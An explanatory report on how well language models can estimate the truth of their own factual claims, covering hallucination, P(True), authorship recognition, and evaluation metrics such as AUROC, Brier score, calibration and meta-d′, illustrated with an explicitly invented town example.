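# How well language models can grade the facts they generate

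## What it means for a model to grade its own facts

Self-grading estimates whether a language model's factual statements are true without looking anything up. One run of the model writes the statements, and another run of the same model gives each one a probability of being true. These probabilities are meant to help someone who has no reference at hand, or too many statements to check them all, decide which to keep, which to check and which to withhold.

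In this report, a claim is one statement that a person could check and find true or false. An instance is one run of a model in its own conversation. The grader is the instance or model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true, and the grade is the probability or rating it gives.

### From probabilities to sentences

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, software picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model's context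 is all the text it has to work from at a given moment, such as instructions, a question and its own output so far.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. The model gives each candidate token *w* a raw score *s(w)*, and the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, has the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

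$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Suppose the four candidates above were the whole vocabulary and their probabilities were those at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the most likely candidate becomes more likely. At temperature 2 they flatten to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Near zero the model almost always picks "all". Very high temperatures make the text incoherent. In *Text Generation*, Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) print a sample at temperature 3 that starts with a professor on the phone and stops making sense by its second sentence.

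A date or a surname comes out of the same draw as any other word. Ask for it twice and the answer may change.

The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a vast body of text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and its weights are adjusted to make the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. None of these stages gives the model a table of verified facts to consult.

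### Why fluent text can be false

People usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chat models for the title of his dissertation. Every answer looked like a dissertation title, but none had the right title or year.

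Pretraining teaches the form of such an answer far better than its content. Thousands of sentences show that a day and a month follow "was born on", but no pattern in the language predicts which day and month belong to a particular person. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors.

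Their proof bears on self-grading because it links a model's mistakes in writing to its mistakes in judging. The proof uses the model to sort a half-and-half mix of valid statements and errors, calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in this sorting, minus some correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. So a model that sorts badly will write a lot of falsehoods. But this sorting relies only on the probability the model gives each statement, without asking the model anything. The theorem doesn't settle how well a model will grade a claim when asked about it directly.

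Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a blank or a wrong one, so a guess can only help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two other explanations from the literature: a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and the tendency of human raters to reward answers that agree with them. All of these could contribute to the same wrong answer.

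### Five facts about a small town

Suppose a user asks a language model for five facts about Callow Ferry, an invented town with a short encyclopedia entry and a handful of local web pages. Software splits the reply into claims and opens a new conversation for each, where the model sees only that claim and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The software then records the probability that the model assigns to "A" as its next token. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence the same way, by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A person then checks each claim against the county records. The grades in this example are also invented.

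| Claim | Grade | County records |
|---|---|---|
| Callow Ferry stands on a river | 0.97 | True |
| The engineer of Callow Ferry's bridge grew up in the town | 0.75 | False |
| Callow Ferry's railway station closed in 1964 | 0.70 | True |
| Callow Ferry has a Thursday market | 0.40 | True |
| Callow Ferry's bridge opened in 1871 | 0.35 | False |

Suppose the user keeps any claim graded 0.9 or above, checks those graded from 0.5 up to 0.9, and withholds the rest. The user then keeps the claim about the river and has a person check the claims about the station and the engineer. That person removes the one about the engineer because it is false. The rule correctly withholds the bridge's date, but it also withholds the true claim about the market. A user who kept everything above 0.5 without checking would have printed the false claim about the engineer.

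Five claims are far too few to tell whether this grader is any good. With a few hundred, we could check how often a true claim gets a higher grade than a false one (AUROC) and whether claims graded 70% are true 70% of the time (calibration).

The two false claims have different causes. For the bridge, suppose the model spread its probability thinly over a dozen plausible years and 1871 happened to be sampled. A grader that sees the date afresh would find it little more probable than the neighbouring years, so it gives the claim a low grade. For the engineer, suppose many pages mention his name and the town together because he built the bridge, and the weights now link the two strongly. The grader has the same weights as the instance that wrote the claim, so it makes the same mistake. Self-grading has a decent chance of catching an error that came from sampling, but a much smaller chance of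 catching one that is in the weights.

Grading can also be done in a new conversation to reduce the influence of the original answer. Once "1871" is in the context, the model conditions every later token on it and is likely to continue with text that treats the date as settled. A new instance hasn't already given that date as its answer.

### Why the grader does not know that it wrote the claim

Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network while it runs, not the weights. When the instance that wrote the five facts finishes, the model keeps nothing from the conversation, so the grader has only the text that someone pastes into its prompt.

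Commercial systems work the same way. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software must send the whole conversation again with each request. (A test feature can store a conversation on Anthropic's side for a short time, but a new conversation still starts empty.) The guide also notes that a developer can write the earlier replies in that history by hand. Even within a single conversation, then, the model receives its own words and words someone else wrote for it in the same form. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the study behind much of the later work on self-grading, notes that its models also had no explicit way to tell their own tokens from a third party's.

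A model might still recognise its own writing by its style, without remembering having written it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of self-awareness and related abilities, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". The evidence that models can do it is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500, then asked each model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. They nearly always named a GPT or Claude model, apparently because they associated good writing with those families. The researchers also asked each model a simpler question, whether it had written the text itself. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

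Some earlier positive results are weaker than they first appeared. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that a small model could distinguish its own text from human text and, on most of their datasets, from other models' text. When they evened out the lengths of the texts, the model lost most of its ability to distinguish its text from other models' text, but it could still distinguish it from human text, though less well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other studies with mixed results, including one in which models simply chose whichever answer seemed best.

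*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the most serious evidence on the other side. The researchers measured how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities while it reads a text. Each of five fine-tuned models concentrated its probabilities more when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions, so fine-tuned models do respond to their own text in a distinct way. The effect grew with model size, and was absent in models of around two billion parameters and in a large model that had only been pretrained. Llama-3.1-70B could also often report that the experimenters had planted the opening of its answer, but it did so by comparing the answer with a plan it had formed while reading the user's question. When the researchers replaced that stored plan with one that matched the planted words, the reports largely stopped.

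A grader that sees only "Callow Ferry's bridge opened in 1871" has no earlier question in its context, so it has no plan to compare the claim with. Six words also show very little style. The grader probably doesn't recognise the claim as its own, although the wording may still seem slightly more natural to it than someone else's would. Neither Bai and colleagues nor G. and Lindsey tested the strongest models of late 2026, so this may not hold for them.

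### Three questions that sound alike

"Does the model know this?" can mean at least three things: whether the claim is true, whether this model would answer the question correctly, or whether the fact was in its training data.

In most self-grading, the model judges whether an answer or claim is true. One method is P(True), the probability a model puts on "true" when it sees a question and a proposed answer. The model can also state its confidence in a finished answer as a number or phrase, or check a list claim by claim. All three address what Kadavath and colleagues call a question about the world, because whether the answer is right doesn't depend on the model that supplied it.

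P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, predicted from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues treat it as a question about the model, because models differ in what they can answer. They concede that a model trained to predict this may only be learning how hard questions are in general. A correct answer also doesn't necessarily show much knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number in that range at random.

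The direct way to answer the training-data question is to search the training data, but outsiders usually can't. Training a model on coverage statements, sentences about what the training data does or does not contain, is an attempt to have the model answer the question instead.

A claim can be in a model's training data and still be false, for example if a local web page misdates a bridge. A model may also accept the claim that a station "closed in 1964" when it sees it, yet give a different year each time someone asks when the station closed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured a similar gap on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually got each of four differently worded questions right, two of which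 reversed the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The test infers storage from the models' behaviour because their training data is not public.

Someone deciding whether to print a bridge's date ultimately needs to know only whether the date is correct. If the model reliably answers such questions, that is good evidence that the date is correct. The fact's presence in the training data is weaker evidence, because the source may have been wrong and the model can store the right date but still write a different one.

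## Measuring a grader against chance

If nine out of ten claims in a list are true, a grader that calls all of them true is right 90% of the time, even with no information about the claims. A score therefore means little until it is compared with chance, the score a grader with no information would get. Chance differs between measures, and for some measures it depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true.

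### Four scores for the same ten claims

Suppose a person has checked ten claims and found six true and four false, so the base rate is 0.60. The grader scored the true claims 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the false ones 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

AUROC measures how well the grades put true claims above false ones. Pair each of the $n_T$ true claims with each of the $n_F$ false ones. A pair scores 1 if the true claim *i* has a higher grade *g* than the false claim *j*, a half if the grades tie, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

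$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_T\, n_F}\sum_{i\,\text{true}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{false}}\left(\mathbf{1}[g_i > g_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[g_i = g_j]\right)$$

| Grade of the false claim | True claims with a higher grade | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The 24 pairs score 18.5 points, so the AUROC is 18.5/24, or 0.77. Random grades score 0.5 on average, and giving every claim the same grade also scores 0.5, because every pair ties. Neither figure depends on the base rate. With so few claims, though, luck can change the score a lot. There are 210 ways to spread four "false" labels over these ten grades, and 21 of them give an AUROC of 0.77 or more, so a grader whose grades were unrelated to the truth would do this well one time in ten.

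The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's grade and its truth value *y*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i - y_i)^2$$

The six true claims add 0.3125 to the sum and the four false ones add 1.64, nearly half of it from the false claim graded 0.9. Dividing the total of 1.9525 by ten gives 0.195.

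Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as the chance Brier score for two-way choices, which is what a grader gets by always answering 50%. That is too easy a comparison when the base rate is not one half. If the base rate is *p* and the grader gives every claim the same grade *c*, the Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The best constant grade is therefore the base rate itself. Always saying 60% scores 0.24 on the ten claims, so the grader's 0.195 is an improvement of about 19%. The choice of baseline matters more when most claims are true. With a base rate of 90%, always saying 90% scores 0.09. A grader that scored 0.15 on such a list would look good against 0.25 and yet be worse than a constant. (The constant does need someone to know the base rate, but checking a modest random sample by hand is enough to estimate it.)

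Calibration concerns whether the grades match the frequencies. The mean grade in the example is 0.725 and only 0.60 of the claims are true, so the grader is overconfident by 12.5 percentage points on average. Expected calibration error looks for such gaps at each level of confidence. It sorts the claims into bins by grade and averages the gap in each bin between the share of true claims, acc(*b*), and the mean grade, conf(*b*), weighted by the number of claims $n_b$ in the bin:

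$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The calibration error depends on how the claims are divided into bins. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. On the ten claims, ten bins of equal width give an error of 0.245, and two bins of five claims each give 0.125. Much of the larger figure is an artefact of having so few claims in each bin. If a bin holds a single claim graded 0.6, its gap is at least 0.4 whether the claim is true or false, even if the grader is perfectly calibrated.

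Calibration error also has no useful chance level. A grader that gives every claim a score equal to the base rate gets an error of zero, the best possible, but its scores don't help the user choose which claims to check.

Accuracy above a threshold is closest to what a user does with the grades. It is the share of true claims among those graded *t* or more:

$$A(t) = \frac{\text{number of true claims with } g \ge t}{\text{number of claims with } g \ge t}$$

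Keeping the claims graded 0.8 or higher leaves five, four of them true, so *A*(0.8) is 80%. Chance is the base rate of 60%, because a random selection of any size is 60% true on average. The margin over chance is again thin, since five claims drawn at random would include at least four true ones 26% of the time. *A*(0.8) should be reported with the number of claims kept, because this threshold discards half the list, including two of the six true claims.

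### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

Subtracting 0.125 from each of the ten grades makes the mean grade match the base rate. The Brier score falls from 0.195 to 0.180, but the AUROC stays at 0.77 because the order of the claims hasn't changed. Anyone with a few hundred checked claims can improve calibration with an adjustment like this, but raising the AUROC requires changing the order.

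In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe an extreme case in which a participant gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1 because the ranking is perfect. But if 60% of the answers were correct, the Brier score would be about 0.39, far worse than always saying 50%, because the participant is 99% confident in every wrong answer.

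The opposite failure, good calibration with no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is easier to miss. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right 80% of the time and gives 95% confidence to its correct answers and 60% to its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.16, but its wrong answers all get lower confidence than its right ones. Ranking the two models by calibration error alone would put Model A first, even though its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong.

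Like a grader that always answers "true", Model A has an accuracy of 90% on a list with a 90% base rate of true claims, and it does not distinguish one claim from another. An accuracy figure for a grader is therefore close to worthless without the base rate.

Beating a constant isn't a very demanding test either. Longer answers may be wrong more often, in which case a simple word count would rank answers better than chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore compares each method's AUROC with that of a token count on the same responses, and resamples the responses 1,000 times to see how much the difference varies. When *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) ranked 14 methods on question-answering datasets, answer length came in the top three 31% of the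 time, and P(True) 25% of the time. Length did much worse in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), where it came last whenever a language model decided which answers were correct. Length seems to be a stronger baseline on some datasets than on others, so each evaluation has to measure it again.

### Knowing the subject and knowing one's own errors

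A grader can get a high AUROC just by having learned a lot about the subject. If it has learned when Callow Ferry's bridge opened, it will give a wrong date a low grade without any insight into its own mistakes. Psychologists have long had a method for separating knowledge from this kind of insight in people. They call answering the question the type-1 task and judging whether one's own answer was right the type-2 task.

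The method comes from signal detection theory, a model of how an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Take a model that has to answer "true" or "false" to a series of statements. The theory assumes that each statement produces a single number, the evidence, drawn from a bell curve. False statements have one curve and true statements another with a higher mean, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "true" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. The distance between the two means is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the model tells the two kinds of statement apart:

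$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of true statements that the model labels true, *F* is the share of false statements that it labels true, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the model labels 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones as true, then d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer is more confident the farther the evidence lies from the criterion. If d′ is small, the evidence lies near the criterion for both right and wrong answers, so even ideal confidence can barely separate them. Confidence separates them better when d′ is large, because the evidence tends to lie far from the criterion for right answers and only just on the wrong side of it for most wrong ones.

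Task performance has a large effect on AUROC. Under the model, an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer and a d′ of 1 gets 69% of answers correct and has an AUROC of about 0.66 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. With a d′ of 3, it gets 93% correct and has an AUROC of about 0.90. The observer uses its evidence perfectly when rating its confidence in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from how well it does the task.

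Meta-d′ corrects for this by running the model backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the real one gave. It is in the same units as d′, so the two can form a ratio:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows, and a ratio of 0 means they are unrelated to correctness. If d′ is 2 and the ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7.

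The ratio can also exceed 1. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets this as confidence that draws on information beyond what produced the answer. This could happen in self-grading, where a second instance of the model reads the claim and may recall facts that the first didn't use to write it.

### The ratio in language models

Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each sentence went into a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 sentences for each model, and the other two had 10,000.

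| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
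| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios are below 1, but none is close to 0. The effect of the correction is clearest for GPT-5, whose AUROC drops from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on speech or writing while its ratio hardly changes. The drop reflects a task that was harder for the model rather than a loss of self-knowledge. The rank correlation between AUROC and d′ is 0.9 across the nine combinations. AUROC and the ratio can also rank results differently. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

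The theory behind these numbers assumes a single dimension of evidence with bell curves of equal width. It's not obvious that this describes a language model such as GPT-5, which by default reasons at some length before it answers. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent work in psychology that disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of d′ and of a general tendency to be confident. All three tasks concern a sentence the model has in front of it, so we can learn little from the results about recalling a fact such as the opening date of a bridge.

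Recall raises a more basic difficulty, because an instance that writes "the bridge opened in 1871" has chosen among many possible years, so there are no two alternatives from which to compute d′. Some studies instead treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of stimulus. Dai and Wang did this for six models on exam questions, school maths problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.74, and it changed with the rating scale the prompt asked for. But Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how often correct and incorrect answers receive a confidence above some cut-off, so d′ is no longer a separate measure of how well the model does the task.

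Cacioli made the same choice in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, from March 2026, and has since withdrawn it. When both quantities come from one table of confidence against correctness, the ratio is close to 1 by construction, and the remaining variation mostly reflects whether confidence is more spread out among correct answers or among wrong ones. In Cacioli's own data, the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with that difference in spread. The objection seems right, and it also applies to Dai and Wang's ratios. Those ratios put the six models in the same order as plain AUROC does, so calculating them adds nothing to the ranking. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, from April 2026, cites Cacioli's withdrawn ratios as evidence that a model's self-monitoring varies between subjects.

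Cacioli's replacement works for open-ended questions:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before we see the confidence, and *I* is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Both are in bits. The measure is 0 if the confidence doesn't reduce the uncertainty. It doesn't assume normal distributions or a two-way choice.

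The study tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions typed into a search engine, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and did not ask the models how certain they were. On the trivia questions at temperature 1, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base version of Llama-3, 26% for its instruction-tuned version, 21% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma-2. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models, so the variation between subjects remained after the change of measure.

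Keeping only the more confident half of the answers would raise accuracy from 48% to 74% with base Llama-3, and from 63% to 80% with Gemma-2. Gemma-2 gains less but still ends up ahead because its accuracy was higher to begin with. For someone choosing a model to write facts, the accuracy of the kept answers would matter more than any measure of efficiency. Plain AUROC ranks these four models in the same order as the information measure, so for this sample the correction did not change which model's confidence was judged most informative.

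### When the truth labels are wrong

Every score so far depends on knowing which claims are true. Cacioli's second version, which already used the information measure, reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. This pattern held without exception across the four models, but it was largely an artefact of the marking. Software had marked an answer correct if it closely matched a known answer, and it often missed the right name in a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

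Better marking raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 43% to 56% and moved its confidence from most informative of the four models to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on trivia and was zero on the search questions. Even with the improved software, about 18% of rejected answers are correct.

Random labelling mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli and colleagues derive the effect for errors that have nothing to do with the grades, and their formula simplifies to

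$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

where *a* is the share of claims labelled true that really are true, and *b* is the share of claims labelled false that really are false. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.77 and one label in ten is wrong at random. With a base rate of 60%, the measured AUROC is 0.71. With a base rate of 95% it is only 0.59, because about two thirds of the claims labelled false are then true claims with a wrong label. A shorter formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues takes only the error rate and would give 0.72 in both cases, but it is exact only when half the claims are true. On a list with few false claims, careful checking of the claims labelled false matters more than anything else in the evaluation.

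Random labelling errors at least affect all graders alike, but errors that share a cause with the grades can favour some graders over others. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of marking answers, using four models, four datasets and eight methods of estimating uncertainty. Marking by word overlap with a reference answer tends to penalise long answers. Several of the uncertainty methods also give long answers low confidence, so they appeared to detect errors when they were partly detecting length. On 450 answers marked by people, language models acting as judges agreed with the human markers better than most of the overlap measures did.

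However, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that switching judges can change a method's average score by several hundredths, and that using four judges roughly halves this variation. They also showed that a researcher who picked the most flattering marking method after the fact could raise how often P(True) reached the top three from 25% to 38%. For perplexity, a measure based on the average token probability, the increase was from 13% to 44%.

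In a test of self-grading, the riskiest model to use as the judge is the one being tested. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model both estimates the uncertainty and marks the answers, its errors in the two roles are likely to coincide and inflate the score. Including a reference answer in the judge's prompt reduces this problem. Without one, the model that gave 0.75 to the false claim about Callow Ferry's engineer would probably also mark that claim as true, and its mistake would count as a success.

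## Asking whether a proposed answer is true

The most direct way to grade a claim is to show it to the model and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues formalized this in 2022 and called the resulting grade P(True). Researchers still use P(True) as a baseline for newer self-grading methods.

### The procedure

P(True) uses two prompts. The first contains a question, such as "When did Callow Ferry's bridge open?", and the model samples an answer at temperature 1. If the model answers 1871, software then builds a second prompt that contains the question, "Proposed Answer: 1871", and "Is the proposed answer:" followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". This prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", so the natural continuation is one of the two labels.

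The software reads the probability of each label instead of sampling one. The two probabilities may not add up to 1, because the model can give some probability to other continuations. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, handles this by rescaling, which for lettered options would be

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

If the model gives 0.28 to "(A)" and 0.52 to "(B)", the grade is 0.35. With Phalod's own prompt, the model is instead supposed to answer "True" or "False". Before calculating the grade, the software adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", which are different tokens with the same meaning.

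To help the model, the second prompt can also include worked examples, which are other questions with proposed answers and the correct verdicts. It can also include comparison samples, which are several of the model's own answers to the same question. The prompt lists these under the heading "Here are some brainstormed ideas:" before asking about one of them.

### Results in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained but not fine-tuned. They began with answers written by people. For each multiple-choice question, they took the correct option and a random wrong one, and asked the model separately whether each was true. The 52-billion model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1.

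They then had the models grade their own answers on five tasks. Each model did this with a fixed prompt or with 20 worked examples from the same task, and with or without comparison samples. The appendix shows the P(True) results for each task only as charts, so the findings for individual tasks are mostly about the direction of differences rather than their exact size.

| Task | What the model writes | Findings for P(True) |
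|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | A short answer to a trivia question | Comparison samples helped clearly |
| Lambada | The missing word in a passage | Comparison samples helped clearly |
| Arithmetic | A number | Comparison samples helped clearly; with the fixed prompt, nearly all grades were above 0.5 |
| GSM8k | A worked solution to a school maths problem | Comparison samples helped less; the fixed prompt seemed to select correct answers better than 20 examples did |
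| HumanEval | A short Python program | Same as GSM8k |

Combining 20 examples with comparison samples gave the lowest Brier score on all five tasks. When the largest model graded its own answers, those it graded above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues took as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

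The Brier scores for maths and programming can be misleading. The smaller models got almost every problem wrong, so grading every answer near zero would produce a good score. Some small models look well calibrated on these tasks for the same reason.

### Where the grades went wrong

With the fixed prompt, most grades were close to 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. The largest model still tended to grade its right answers higher, so its grades were useful for ranking answers, but not as estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. A user who kept only answers graded 90% or above would have kept almost none.

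The fixed prompt contains six handwritten worked examples, three with the verdict "True", which may have moved the grades towards one half. Twenty examples from the task itself also show roughly how often answers to that task are correct, which would explain why additional examples mostly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. But someone has to check those 20 answers first, so the best results in the study depended on a small amount of labelled data.

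Models also found their own answers harder to grade than a smaller model's. When Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size grade answers from every other size, the AUROC was always higher for answers from smaller models. Base rates can't explain this, because AUROC doesn't depend on them. It probably happens because a model's wrong answers already seemed plausible to it when it wrote them. A weak model might answer that Callow Ferry's bridge opened in 1066, which a stronger model can easily reject, while the stronger model's own mistake would be a more believable Victorian date.

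A third problem appeared in an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which became the right answer whenever the replaced option had been correct. Accuracy fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 examples didn't help. A model can choose among four options by comparing them, but to reject them all it must judge each one. Asking "true or false?" about a single answer requires the same kind of judgement without using "none of the above" as an option.

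The probability a model gives to "none of the above" can still help predict whether its chosen answer is right. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model wrote up to four different answers to each question and then chose among them. The probability of the chosen answer barely predicted whether it was right (AUROC 0.53). When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option and treated a low probability for it as a sign of confidence, the AUROC rose to 0.73. A model may rarely choose this option but still give it more probability when the other answers are bad.

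### Do the other answers help?

Ren and colleagues also tested a version of P(True). Kadavath and colleagues had found that comparison samples helped, but here they made PaLM-2 worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.74 when the prompt included one answer to 0.69 when it also included the others. GPT-3 was close to chance either way, at 0.48 and 0.51.

The difference may come from repeated answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model all five samples, including duplicates. A model shown 1874 four times and 1871 once can infer that 1871 was an unusual draw. Ren and colleagues removed duplicates from the list, which removed this clue. If so, most of the benefit comes from showing how often the model repeats an answer, which consistency methods measure directly. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is untested.

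### From sorting errors to writing errors

Intuitively, judging an answer should be easier than producing one. Most people can recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. Kalai and colleagues proved a link between errors in writing answers and errors in sorting them. It looks like a mathematical version of this idea, and later work cites it as one.

For a question *c*, let $V_c$ be the set of valid answers and $E_c$ the set of plausible wrong ones. Training text follows a distribution *p* that contains only valid answers, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat{p}$. The writing error, err, is the probability that the model's answer is wrong. The sorting test is an even mix of valid answers drawn from *p* and wrong answers drawn uniformly at random. The model's probabilities sort the mix, with an answer counting as valid if its probability is above $1/\min_c|E_c|$. Then

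$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of the training text does.

The argument is short if every question has the same number of wrong answers, |*E*|. Because the mix is half valid and half wrong, twice the sorting error is the sum of two shares:

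- **Wrong answers above the threshold.** Each has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so the model writes these wrong answers at least as often as their share of all wrong answers.
- **Valid text at or below the threshold.** If δ is small, about the same share of the model's output is also at or below the threshold. Valid answers can fill very little of that output, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.

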